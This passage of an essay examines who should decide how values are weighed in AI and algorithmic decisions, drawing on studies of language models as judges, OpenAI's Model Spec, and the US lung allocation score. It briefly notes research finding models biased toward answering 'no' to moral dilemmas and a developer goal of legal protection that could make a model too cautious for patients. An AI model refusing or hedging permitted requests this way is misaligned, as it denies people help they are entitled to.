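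The point about experience is also weaker when the system learns from a survey, because the respondents have lived among other people. It is stronger for cases the survey didn't anticipate. Suppose a woman at the top of the kidney list asks to give her place to her brother. Most people would see that her wish matters, even if they disagreed about granting it. A system that used only weights for age, health and waiting time would leave it out. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the formula omits something relevant, but here it is a reason for a decision rather than a cause of the outcome being predicted.

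### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can respond to the sister's request even if nobody listed it in advance. The user gives the model the case and an instruction, and the model produces a verdict without anyone specifying a loss ratio.

Some evidence suggests models have learned a good deal about how people weigh things. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The questions included how many minutes a police traffic stop should take and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest gave an ideal one. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its answers often fell within the usual range of human answers. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), which used more than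 10,000 simulated judgments, also suggests some models can capture how ordinary people judge what is reasonable.

However, Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers tended to favour governments and companies more than people's answers did, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. The models' answers varied less than people's, so if many courts used the models, the same leaning could affect many cases. By contrast, the different leanings of twelve jurors may partly cancel out.

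Other experiments have tested how models balance legal rules against sympathy or fairness. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

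*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports similar rigidity in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions and compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the law against the justice of the particular case. The models' decisions largely ignored justice when the researchers told them to follow the law, and ignored the law when the researchers told them to decide justly. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the people involved made them a little less rigid.

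The models' decisions were also far less noisy than people's, which supports the argument from consistency. But a model that consistently gives the same verdict under one instruction may give the opposite verdict under another, so whoever writes the instruction can greatly influence how the values are weighed. For example, if a tenant paid late because of a hospital stay, an official who tells the model to "apply the eviction rules" may get a very different decision from one who tells it to "decide what is fair".

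A small change in wording can change a model's moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that most of the models tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was phrased, a bias that people did not show. A model with this bias might answer "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when the same person asks whether to keep quiet.

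GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old models as of December 2026, and newer ones may be less rigid. Developers can also test for a bias towards "no" by asking each question both ways, and try to train it away. It is less clear whether they should train away rigidity. According to a *Washington Post* article quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the judges' response to sympathy could show either their fallibility or their superior wisdom. Posner leans towards the second explanation. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", noting that they apply rules as rigidly as AI does.

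### No outcome to check against

Researchers can settle an argument about who predicts better by waiting to see what happens. Suppose two bail systems predict equally well, but the first treats a needless detention as one-ninth as bad as a missed rearrest, and the second treats it as half as bad. After a year, the first system will have jailed more people and allowed fewer rearrests. Everyone would have expected that result, so supporters of either ratio could call the year a success.

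The main difference between weighing values and predicting is that value judgments have no agreed outcome to check them against. An AI can earn more authority to prescribe acne cream by building up a record of safe prescriptions, but it can't build up a record of correctly deciding how much liberty is worth.

Developers can instead measure how often a system agrees with people. That is a good test of whether the system has learned people's values, but it can't show that the system weighs values better than people do. The system's score falls whenever it disagrees with them, even if they are wrong. By contrast, researchers could show that Burgess's points score predicted better than prison psychiatrists because parole records revealed which prediction was right when the two disagreed.

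One reply is that moral judgments can be better or worse even when no outcome can test them. We don't need to see an outcome to know that giving white patients priority for kidneys is wrong. We can also criticise judgments that contradict each other, leave out an important fact, or change when only the defendant's name changes, and we can ask whether people would still accept a judgment after learning the facts and hearing the best objections. An AI system might pass these tests more often than a tired judge.

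This reply is right, and it means people can rule out many bad systems. But several consistent and well-informed weightings may pass every test. For example, loss ratios of 1/9 and 1/2 can both be free of contradiction and prejudice, and thoughtful people could defend either.

Some philosophers think there may be no single right answer in such cases. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) explains an argument by Ruth Chang. Suppose someone has to choose between a secure job as an accountant and a fulfilling one as a musician, and neither seems better. If the jobs were equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should make that job the better choice. Often it doesn't, so the jobs can't have been equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". In Kozlovski's view, an AI has no best answer to find in these cases, and people have to commit to one of the options.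 Society faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether to help the worst-off or those who would benefit most.

The example may show only that people compare jobs imprecisely. Someone who can't judge the value of a career to within $5,000 a year won't be swayed by $500, even if one job really is better. Even if the options are on a par, a court can't let each judge make a personal commitment, because similar defendants would then be treated differently. The court would need a shared commitment, which an AI system could apply once people had made it.

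Another reply is that people already defer to friends, clergy and hospital ethics committees on moral questions without any record of how often these advisers are right, and some people find AI advice at least as good. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

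These ratings show that people find the advice convincing, which doesn't make it right. People can also reject an adviser's conclusion if they find the reasons weak. The reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision, a problem raised in Posner's lecture. So the comparison with advisers supports consulting an AI about values much more than obeying one, especially when the person affected can't refuse.

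### Would a correct weighting be enough?

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that even if an AI system found the correct weighting and every expert agreed, people facing life in prison or the refusal of a life-saving treatment would still deserve a decision from a person who understands what it means for their particular life. That person must also take responsibility for the decision and tell them about it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" and considers it part of the respect that people owe one another. Judges and doctors who hand such decisions to AI also harm themselves, because they stop exercising their own moral abilities.

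Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should discuss which ones. This objection doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes, so improving the AI would not answer it.

However, human decision-makers don't always bear the moral weight either. Utah's judges made their initial release decisions from a file, without a hearing. Human decisions can also do harm. In the New York simulation, the algorithm could have jailed far fewer people than the judges did, without increasing missed hearings. Some of the people it would have spared might rather be released by a machine than jailed by a person who understood their situation.

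That reply is strongest where the human process clearly does worse by a standard everyone accepts. When people disagree about the standard, as with the value of liberty, it is less clear what the defendant would gain by giving up a human decision. Posner took a similar view of close calls. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he would rather have a human "flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result.

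Consent can give an AI system some of the authority it otherwise lacks to weigh values. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI system for settling disputes. Two companies that agree to use such a system have accepted its way of weighing their interests, at least if they understand it, but a defendant at a bail hearing has made no such agreement.

### The developer's priorities

A general-purpose model comes with priorities that its developer has chosen. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading AI companies around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. Under these values, models should be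 faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency (people's ability to choose for themselves), and act with care.

The stated aim is to help models use good judgment where their instructions run out, which is often where value-laden decisions arise. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict, and that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. In a bail case, minimizing harm could favour jailing a dangerous defendant while protecting human agency could favour release, and the list of values doesn't supply a loss ratio for weighing one against the other.

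OpenAI doesn't want its models to settle such questions for society. In the new text, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants or what a future society should choose. The model should point out consequences that people may have overlooked and help them reflect. *Our approach to the Model Spec* also explains that OpenAI doesn't train models to choose which instructions to follow according to their own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

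This restraint works best when the user has already decided how to weigh the values. If a court asks only whether to release a defendant, any definite answer involves a weighting that the court didn't provide and that depends largely on the model's training. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec, and that developers and users can direct the model only within the boundaries OpenAI sets. The company also says that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes, so a court couldn't tell from reading it exactly what weighting it was getting.

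A developer also has its own interests. The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is a normal aim for a business, but it could make a model too cautious for a patient who would accept a risky treatment. The developer can also change its priorities. The October revision dropped earlier instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, a change Mowshowitz considers a mistake.

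Choosing between AI developers is partly a choice of values. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner makes this point about an old legal dispute over whether a contract is a promise people should keep or an option to perform or pay damages, and argues that choosing a language model is now an exercise of legal judgment.

Published priorities have an advantage over a judge's private ones because the public can read and criticise them. A court could also rely less on the developer's defaults by writing its own loss ratio into the instructions. It would help if newer models follow instructions as rigidly as those Katz and Zamir tested. But by setting the ratio, the court would be weighing the values itself.

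## Who should decide how much each value counts?

If a court writes its own loss ratio into an AI system's instructions, someone still has to choose that ratio. Legislators, an expert agency, the judge in each case, the person affected, or members of the public could do it. If none of them does, the company that built the system or the office that bought it will have chosen by default.

Patients usually have the best claim to decide how much each value counts in their own treatment. When people compete for the same organ, or the state can lock someone up, the best candidate is probably a public body that publishes its weights, shows how other weights would change the results, and has to answer objections. The American system for allocating donated lungs has come closer to this than most, although its board changed the weights in 2025 without consulting the public first.

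### Legislatures

Elected legislators have the strongest claim to make choices that bind everyone, because opponents can fight a bill in public and voters can remove the people who passed it. Kentucky's legislators made such a choice in 2011, when they recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

The main objection is that legislators seldom have the time or knowledge to set detailed weights, and they find it easier to agree on a list of good aims than to rank them. In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain that American federal law and regulations require officials to rank transplant patients by medical urgency, but also to avoid futile transplants, give patients access to organs, meet children's particular needs and place organs efficiently. The sickest patient is often not the one who would live longest with new lungs,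 and because the law doesn't assign weights to these aims, somebody else has to decide how much each one counts.

### An expert body: the US lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) decides how much each value counts in allocating donor lungs. It runs the US organ waiting lists under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). A committee that includes transplant doctors and patients drafts the lung policy, and the network's board votes on it.

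An expert body can find out what effects a set of weights would have before adopting it, and revise the weights as evidence comes in. The main objection to leaving the choice to experts is that expertise about facts doesn't extend to values. A transplant surgeon can estimate better than most people how long a patient will live, but has no special knowledge of how much priority a child should get over an adult.

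Until 2023, the network sorted lung patients into 36 classes, and those within 250 nautical miles (about 460 km) of the donor came first. A desperately ill patient 251 nautical miles away could therefore rank below a healthier one 249 nautical miles away. Nobody had calculated how much each factor counted until analysts worked backwards from the rules. For lungs from adult donors, they found that distance made up 81% of a patient's priority, medical need and prospects 10%, blood type 5% and age 4%.

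In 2020, the network surveyed people about what they thought should count. It used the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which people compare aims two at a time and say how much more one matters than the other. If someone thinks urgency and long-term survival matter equally, and each matters three times as much as short travel, the weights would be in the ratio 3:3:1, or about 43%, 43% and 14%.

The survey drew 196 responses. According to committee minutes from OPTN (2020), 44% of participants worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients. Participants gave most priority to children, survival after a lung transplant, survival on the waiting list, and people whose biology makes them hard to match. They cared less about efficiency, except for those who worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, offer them to hospitals and arrange the flights.

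An average can also hide disagreement. When the committee's own members did the exercise, over 90% of them put hard-to-match patients ahead of efficiency, according to minutes from OPTN (2020). But they split evenly on how to weigh survival after a transplant against priority for people who had previously donated an organ.

The committee used the survey to choose which weights to test, rather than adopting the answers as the weights. Staff helped members translate weights into what OPTN (2020) calls "exchange rates", such as how much sicker an adult must be to rank above a child. A public online tool let anyone change the weights and see how the order of a sample list changed. The committee then had analysts simulate six sets of weights. The table shows the simulated deaths on the waiting list for each set, compared with 435 under the old rules.

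| Weight on efficiency | Urgency and survival after transplant count equally | Urgency counts twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

Every option was much better than the old rules on this measure, so people with different values could all welcome the reform, but they would still have disagreed about which option to choose. The committee picked equal weights and 10% for efficiency, although there were 29 fewer deaths on the list in the simulation that counted urgency twice as much. Equal weights matched the preference in the survey and gave more credit for years of life after a transplant. The committee also extended its prediction of survival after a transplant from one year to five, partly because people said one year was too short.

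The result was the Composite Allocation Score, which ranks all patients on one scale from 0 to 100. Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each factor, and the score is the sum of each rating times its weight.

| Goal | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
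| Hard-to-match biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for children and past living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10% | 15% |

The ratings contain value judgments too. One day less of expected survival adds far more urgency points for someone with days to live than for someone with most of a year. The committee reasoned that a patient who can wait only four days loses a quarter of their opportunity each day, while a patient who can wait 100 days loses 1%. Someone who valued every day of life equally would have used a straight line instead of a curve, and could have got a different ranking from the same weights.

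### What has happened since 2023

Early results have been good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival after a transplant. The trade publication RT describes a study in which the most urgent 5% of patients were a third as likely to die while waiting as under the system used before 2017. Other changes in medicine may have contributed to both results.

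The simulations did not predict at least one problem. Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to everyone else. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha writes that transplants for type O patients fell unexpectedly after the score began, and that the network adjusted these patients' points in September 2023. The adjustment helped, but the committee was still discussing type O patients' access to lungs two years later, according to minutes from OPTN (2025).

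A second problem led to the change of weights. Procurement organisations sometimes skip patients on the list, which the network calls allocation out of sequence. HRSA reported in October 2025 that this had become more common since the lung score began, and the network's board asked the committee for a solution. The obvious solution was to give more weight to distance, so that fewer faraway hospitals would appear near the top of each list.

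At a meeting on November 17, the committee looked at simulations of three ways to do this. With a 15% weight and a new distance scale, lungs would travel about 100 nautical miles less, according to OPTN (2025). Deaths on the waiting list would rise slightly, within the margin of error. The shortest patients, who already get fewer transplants and are disproportionately women, might get slightly fewer still. Twelve members voted to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring, since skipping was already declining. Nine chose the 15% option as a fallback in case the board insisted on a change, and three abstained.

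Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the 15% weight, according to its own summary (OPTN, 2025). It used an emergency procedure that allows public comment after a change instead of before it. In a February letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups asked when the public would have a say. The new weights were due to take effect on May 7 (Lung Transplant Foundation, *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*), and OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that they did.

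Changing the weight on a value by five percentage points can decide who gets a transplant. Suppose two adults are waiting for the same lungs and would live equally long after a transplant. Patient A is sicker and harder to match but lives far from the donor, while patient B lives nearby. Their ratings are invented and stay the same when the weights change.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
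| Rating for urgency | 60 | 48 |
| Rating for survival after transplant | 60 | 60 |
| Rating for hard-to-match biology | 40 | 0 |
| Rating for efficiency | 30 | 90 |
| **Score with the 2023 weights** | **39** | **36** |
| **Score with the 2026 weights** | **38.5** | **39** |

Patient A would have got the lungs in 2025, but patient B gets them now, even though both patients' health and the predictions about them are unchanged.

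The board had a reasonable case for acting. If staff skip patients often enough, the published weights no longer determine who gets a transplant. The expected harm from the change was also small, and the board was entitled to disagree with its experts about how much efficiency should count. But the experts' main objection was about evidence, because they doubted that the change was needed or would work. The new weights also didn't take effect for more than five months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of an emergency.

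### Front-line professionals

The best argument for letting judges, doctors and caseworkers weigh the values case by case is that they can see facts about a person that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. But people in identical situations then get different treatment depending on who is on duty, as bail judges' widely varying release rates show.

A less familiar example is the lung patients who were skipped when about 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. One committee member estimated that offering lungs to the first 20 patients on a list, one at a time, could take at least 11 hours. Staff who skip ahead to a hospital that is likely to accept may save an organ that would otherwise be wasted. But they are in effect giving efficiency much more weight than the network's published 10%, and a skipped patient may never find out.

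Professional discretion works better when it is limited to exceptions and somebody checks it. The lung system also has a review board for patients whose scores don't reflect their condition. Nine reviewers consider each request, so a patient's priority doesn't depend on one doctor's sympathies.

### The person affected

Patients have the best claim to weigh the risks and benefits of their own treatment, because they will live with the result. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments for doctors. She objects that ranking treatments by how long they extend life builds in a value that the patient may not share. Suppose one treatment offers an average of 24 months of life, many of them in hospital, and another offers 18 months at home. A patient could sensibly prefer the second. McDougall wants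 such systems to be "value-flexible", so that each patient's priorities shape the ranking.

In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022), Jonathan Birch and colleagues likewise argue that clinicians should find out how each patient feels about the risks of false alarms and missed tumours. Patients differ on these risks, but a system that reports only "cancer" or "no cancer" has already applied the same threshold to everyone.

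The main objection to letting patients decide is that few of them arrive at a clinic knowing how much worse one kind of error would be for them than another, and a frightened patient's answer may depend on how the doctor words the question. These practical problems are a reason to ask carefully, and perhaps more than once, but they don't give the developer a better claim to choose.

Individual choice stops working when other people bear the consequences. In the example of three patients and one intensive-care bed, the 30-year-old could sincerely believe that a hospital should save the most years of life, the 55-year-old that it should treat the sickest first, and the 70-year-old that it should save the most lives. Each principle gives the bed to the patient who holds it, so letting patients set their own weights would not settle who gets the bed. Similarly, a defendant can't set the threshold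 for bail, because possible victims share the risk.

Patients waiting for a transplant can still make some choices themselves, such as turning down an organ they consider too risky. They can also help set the weights for everyone, before anybody knows which patients will compete for a particular organ.

### The public

The people who will live under a rule can contribute knowledge and priorities that officials lack. The best-known experiment is *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, who worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers collect surplus food from shops and other donors and deliver it to organisations that feed people. The charity must choose a recipient for each donation, and the nearest is often not the neediest.

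Lee and colleagues invited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff to build the rule. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. The researchers then trained a model on each person's choices. Participants could also write explicit rules, and they chose either the model or the rules, whichever represented them better.

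For each new donation, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, each ranking gives two points to the recipient in first place, one to the second and none to the last. Suppose one model ranks a shelter first, a school second and a clinic last. Another ranks the clinic first, the school second and the shelter last, and the remaining model ranks the school first, the shelter second and the clinic last. The school wins with four points, against three for the shelter and two for the clinic. The method tends to favour recipients that most participants find acceptable over those that divide them.

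Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues found that the shared rule improved how the food was distributed. Building the rule also revealed inconsistencies in the charity's decisions. The participants gave the most weight to the votes of the staff's models, so even in a participatory system somebody had to decide how much each group's opinion should count.

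The main objection is that a small group of volunteers may not represent everyone, and even if they do, the majority can be wrong. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that slavery was wrong however many people supported it. It argues that public preferences should be one input to moral reasoning, in which people test their intuitions against principles and revise both, rather than settle the matter by majority.

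The lung network did something a little like this when its committee used the survey as a guide but not as a binding vote. But fewer than 200 people took part, nearly half of them transplant professionals, and they didn't have to answer one another's objections. Organised deliberation, in which a more representative group hears evidence and argues before it votes, would give better grounds for saying that the weights reflect the public's views. It would also cost more and take longer, which is easier to justify when allocating lungs than when distributing surplus bread.

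### Developers and buyers

If nobody else chooses the weights, the developer's settings apply. A small hospital may have no time to design its own policy, and a carefully chosen default could be better than a hurried local one. But the choice is often invisible to the people it affects and may serve the seller or the buyer. For example, the hospitals that ranked patients by predicted cost had apparently never decided that expensive patients mattered more than sick ones.

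Developers of general-purpose models set default priorities among values in the specifications they write. Publishing these specifications helps, but a court or hospital that buys such a model is still responsible for adopting its priorities.

Public bodies can have accidental defaults too. The old lung rules implicitly gave distance 81% of the weight, and the survey suggests few people would have chosen that figure.

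### What makes a choice of weights legitimate?

Some philosophers argue that even a good set of weights can lack authority. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. Danaher worries that people may be unable to take part in such decisions or understand them. Better outcomes don't remove the problem, for much the same reason that most people would reject rule by a committee of experts who were usually right.

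Danaher's objection applies only partly to the lung score, since anyone can multiply a rating by a weight. It applies more to the statistical models that produce the survival predictions, and most to a language model that gives a verdict without stating any weights.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar distinguishes what power is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to hold it. On his account, a good aim doesn't make up for an improper procedure or an official without the authority to decide. He also argues that members of a community must be able to tell whether the powerful are meeting these standards, so officials owe the whole community, not only the person affected, an explanation of their decisions and the computer systems behind them. By this test, the lung board had a defensible aim and the authority to vote, but its procedure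 was weak because it kept the public out until after the decision.

Babic and colleagues argue instead that people are owed a justification for how a system ranks them. They imagine Tom, who is number 57 in a kidney queue and wants to know why. Software can produce a statistical approximation of how the system ranked him, but that wouldn't tell him whether the ranking was fair. A justification might be that the people ahead of him need a kidney more urgently or would benefit more from one. Babic and colleagues think a reliable system that can be justified in this way can be trusted even if nobody understands its inner workings. They add that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. If a kidney formula were fair except that it penalised drivers of red sports cars, people who understood it perfectly would trust it less.

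Their argument shows why officials need to give good reasons for the weights as well as publish them. But a justification written after a decision may have nothing to do with how the system reached it. Judges who cite risk scores only when the scores support them raise the same problem. Babic and colleagues accept that people can invent justifications, but reply that even a false one gives critics something to examine. When the weights are explicit, critics can examine officials' reasons for them, and those reasons also explain Tom's place in the queue, apart from whatever the prediction models contribute.

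### The case for explicit rules

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein worry less about rule by formula than about the unwanted variation in human judgment that formulas could remove. At one insurance company they describe, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Explicit rules reduce this variation. Whoever writes them also has to state the trade-off, so other people can argue about it.

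The lung case supports the second claim especially well. Under the old rules, patients could not easily see how heavily distance counted against them. When the board moved five points to efficiency, they could see exactly what had changed. This openness made the new weights controversial, but it also made it possible to oppose them. The Lung Transplant Foundation reports that nearly 350 people used its website to comment.

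But explicit rules reduce variation only if people follow them, and the staff who skipped lung patients often didn't. Rules are also harder to agree on than vague standards. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein acknowledge that people often settle for a standard such as "reasonable" care because they can't agree on anything more precise. A vague standard can help legislators avoid a dispute, but whoever is on duty then has to resolve it in each case. When officials make a decision thousands of times, that is usually worse than settling the dispute in the legislature.

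### Five requirements, and how they have worked

These arguments suggest five practical requirements for anyone who sets the weights. The lung network has tried all of them, with mixed results.

Somebody has to be responsible for the decision, so that people know whom to persuade or blame. The lung board's 30–2 vote is on the record, and patient groups knew where to send their objections. But it was still unclear who was responsible. Minutes from OPTN (2026) describe the change as a response to a directive from HRSA, a federal agency, so the board and the agency can each say that the other decided.

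The owner should publish the weights and the scales that turn facts about a person into points. The network published both, so Sinha could point out that the 2025 change took points from type O patients, whom the network had decided to help only two years earlier. Counties that write their own frameworks for bail recommendations could be just as explicit about how much risk they will accept.

People also need to see what different sets of weights would lead to before anyone commits to one. Gupta and colleagues recommend this for lending, because a fairness rule can turn out to have large drawbacks that weren't apparent in advance. The lung committee worked this way in 2021. In 2025 it had only a few weeks, and the board wrote in its summary that the short timeline limited the modelling. Doctors and patients therefore had much less evidence to argue from than in 2021.

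An appeal lets someone challenge a score that misdescribes them. Lung patients can ask the review board for an exception on medical grounds, but not for more efficiency points. An exception also can't help if the score describes a patient correctly but the weights are the problem. A short patient who loses points along with every other short patient needs to challenge the policy, and public comment exists for that purpose.

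Finally, the owner should set a date for reviewing the weights and collect the data the review will need. The UK's liver score had been running for years before its full review. The American board did better on timing. Its resolution required public comment within six months of the change taking effect, and the comment period closed on July 3, 2026. But when a member asked at a June board meeting for public figures on skipped patients for each organ, to help judge the new lung weights, HRSA was still working on them, according to OPTN (2026). A website fault had also kept new comments from appearing online since May 22.

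The resolution's most useful feature may be its expiry date. The 15% weight lapses twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it following public comment. To keep the weight, its supporters must win a second vote after hearing objections, whereas an ordinary rule stays in force until its critics win a vote against it.
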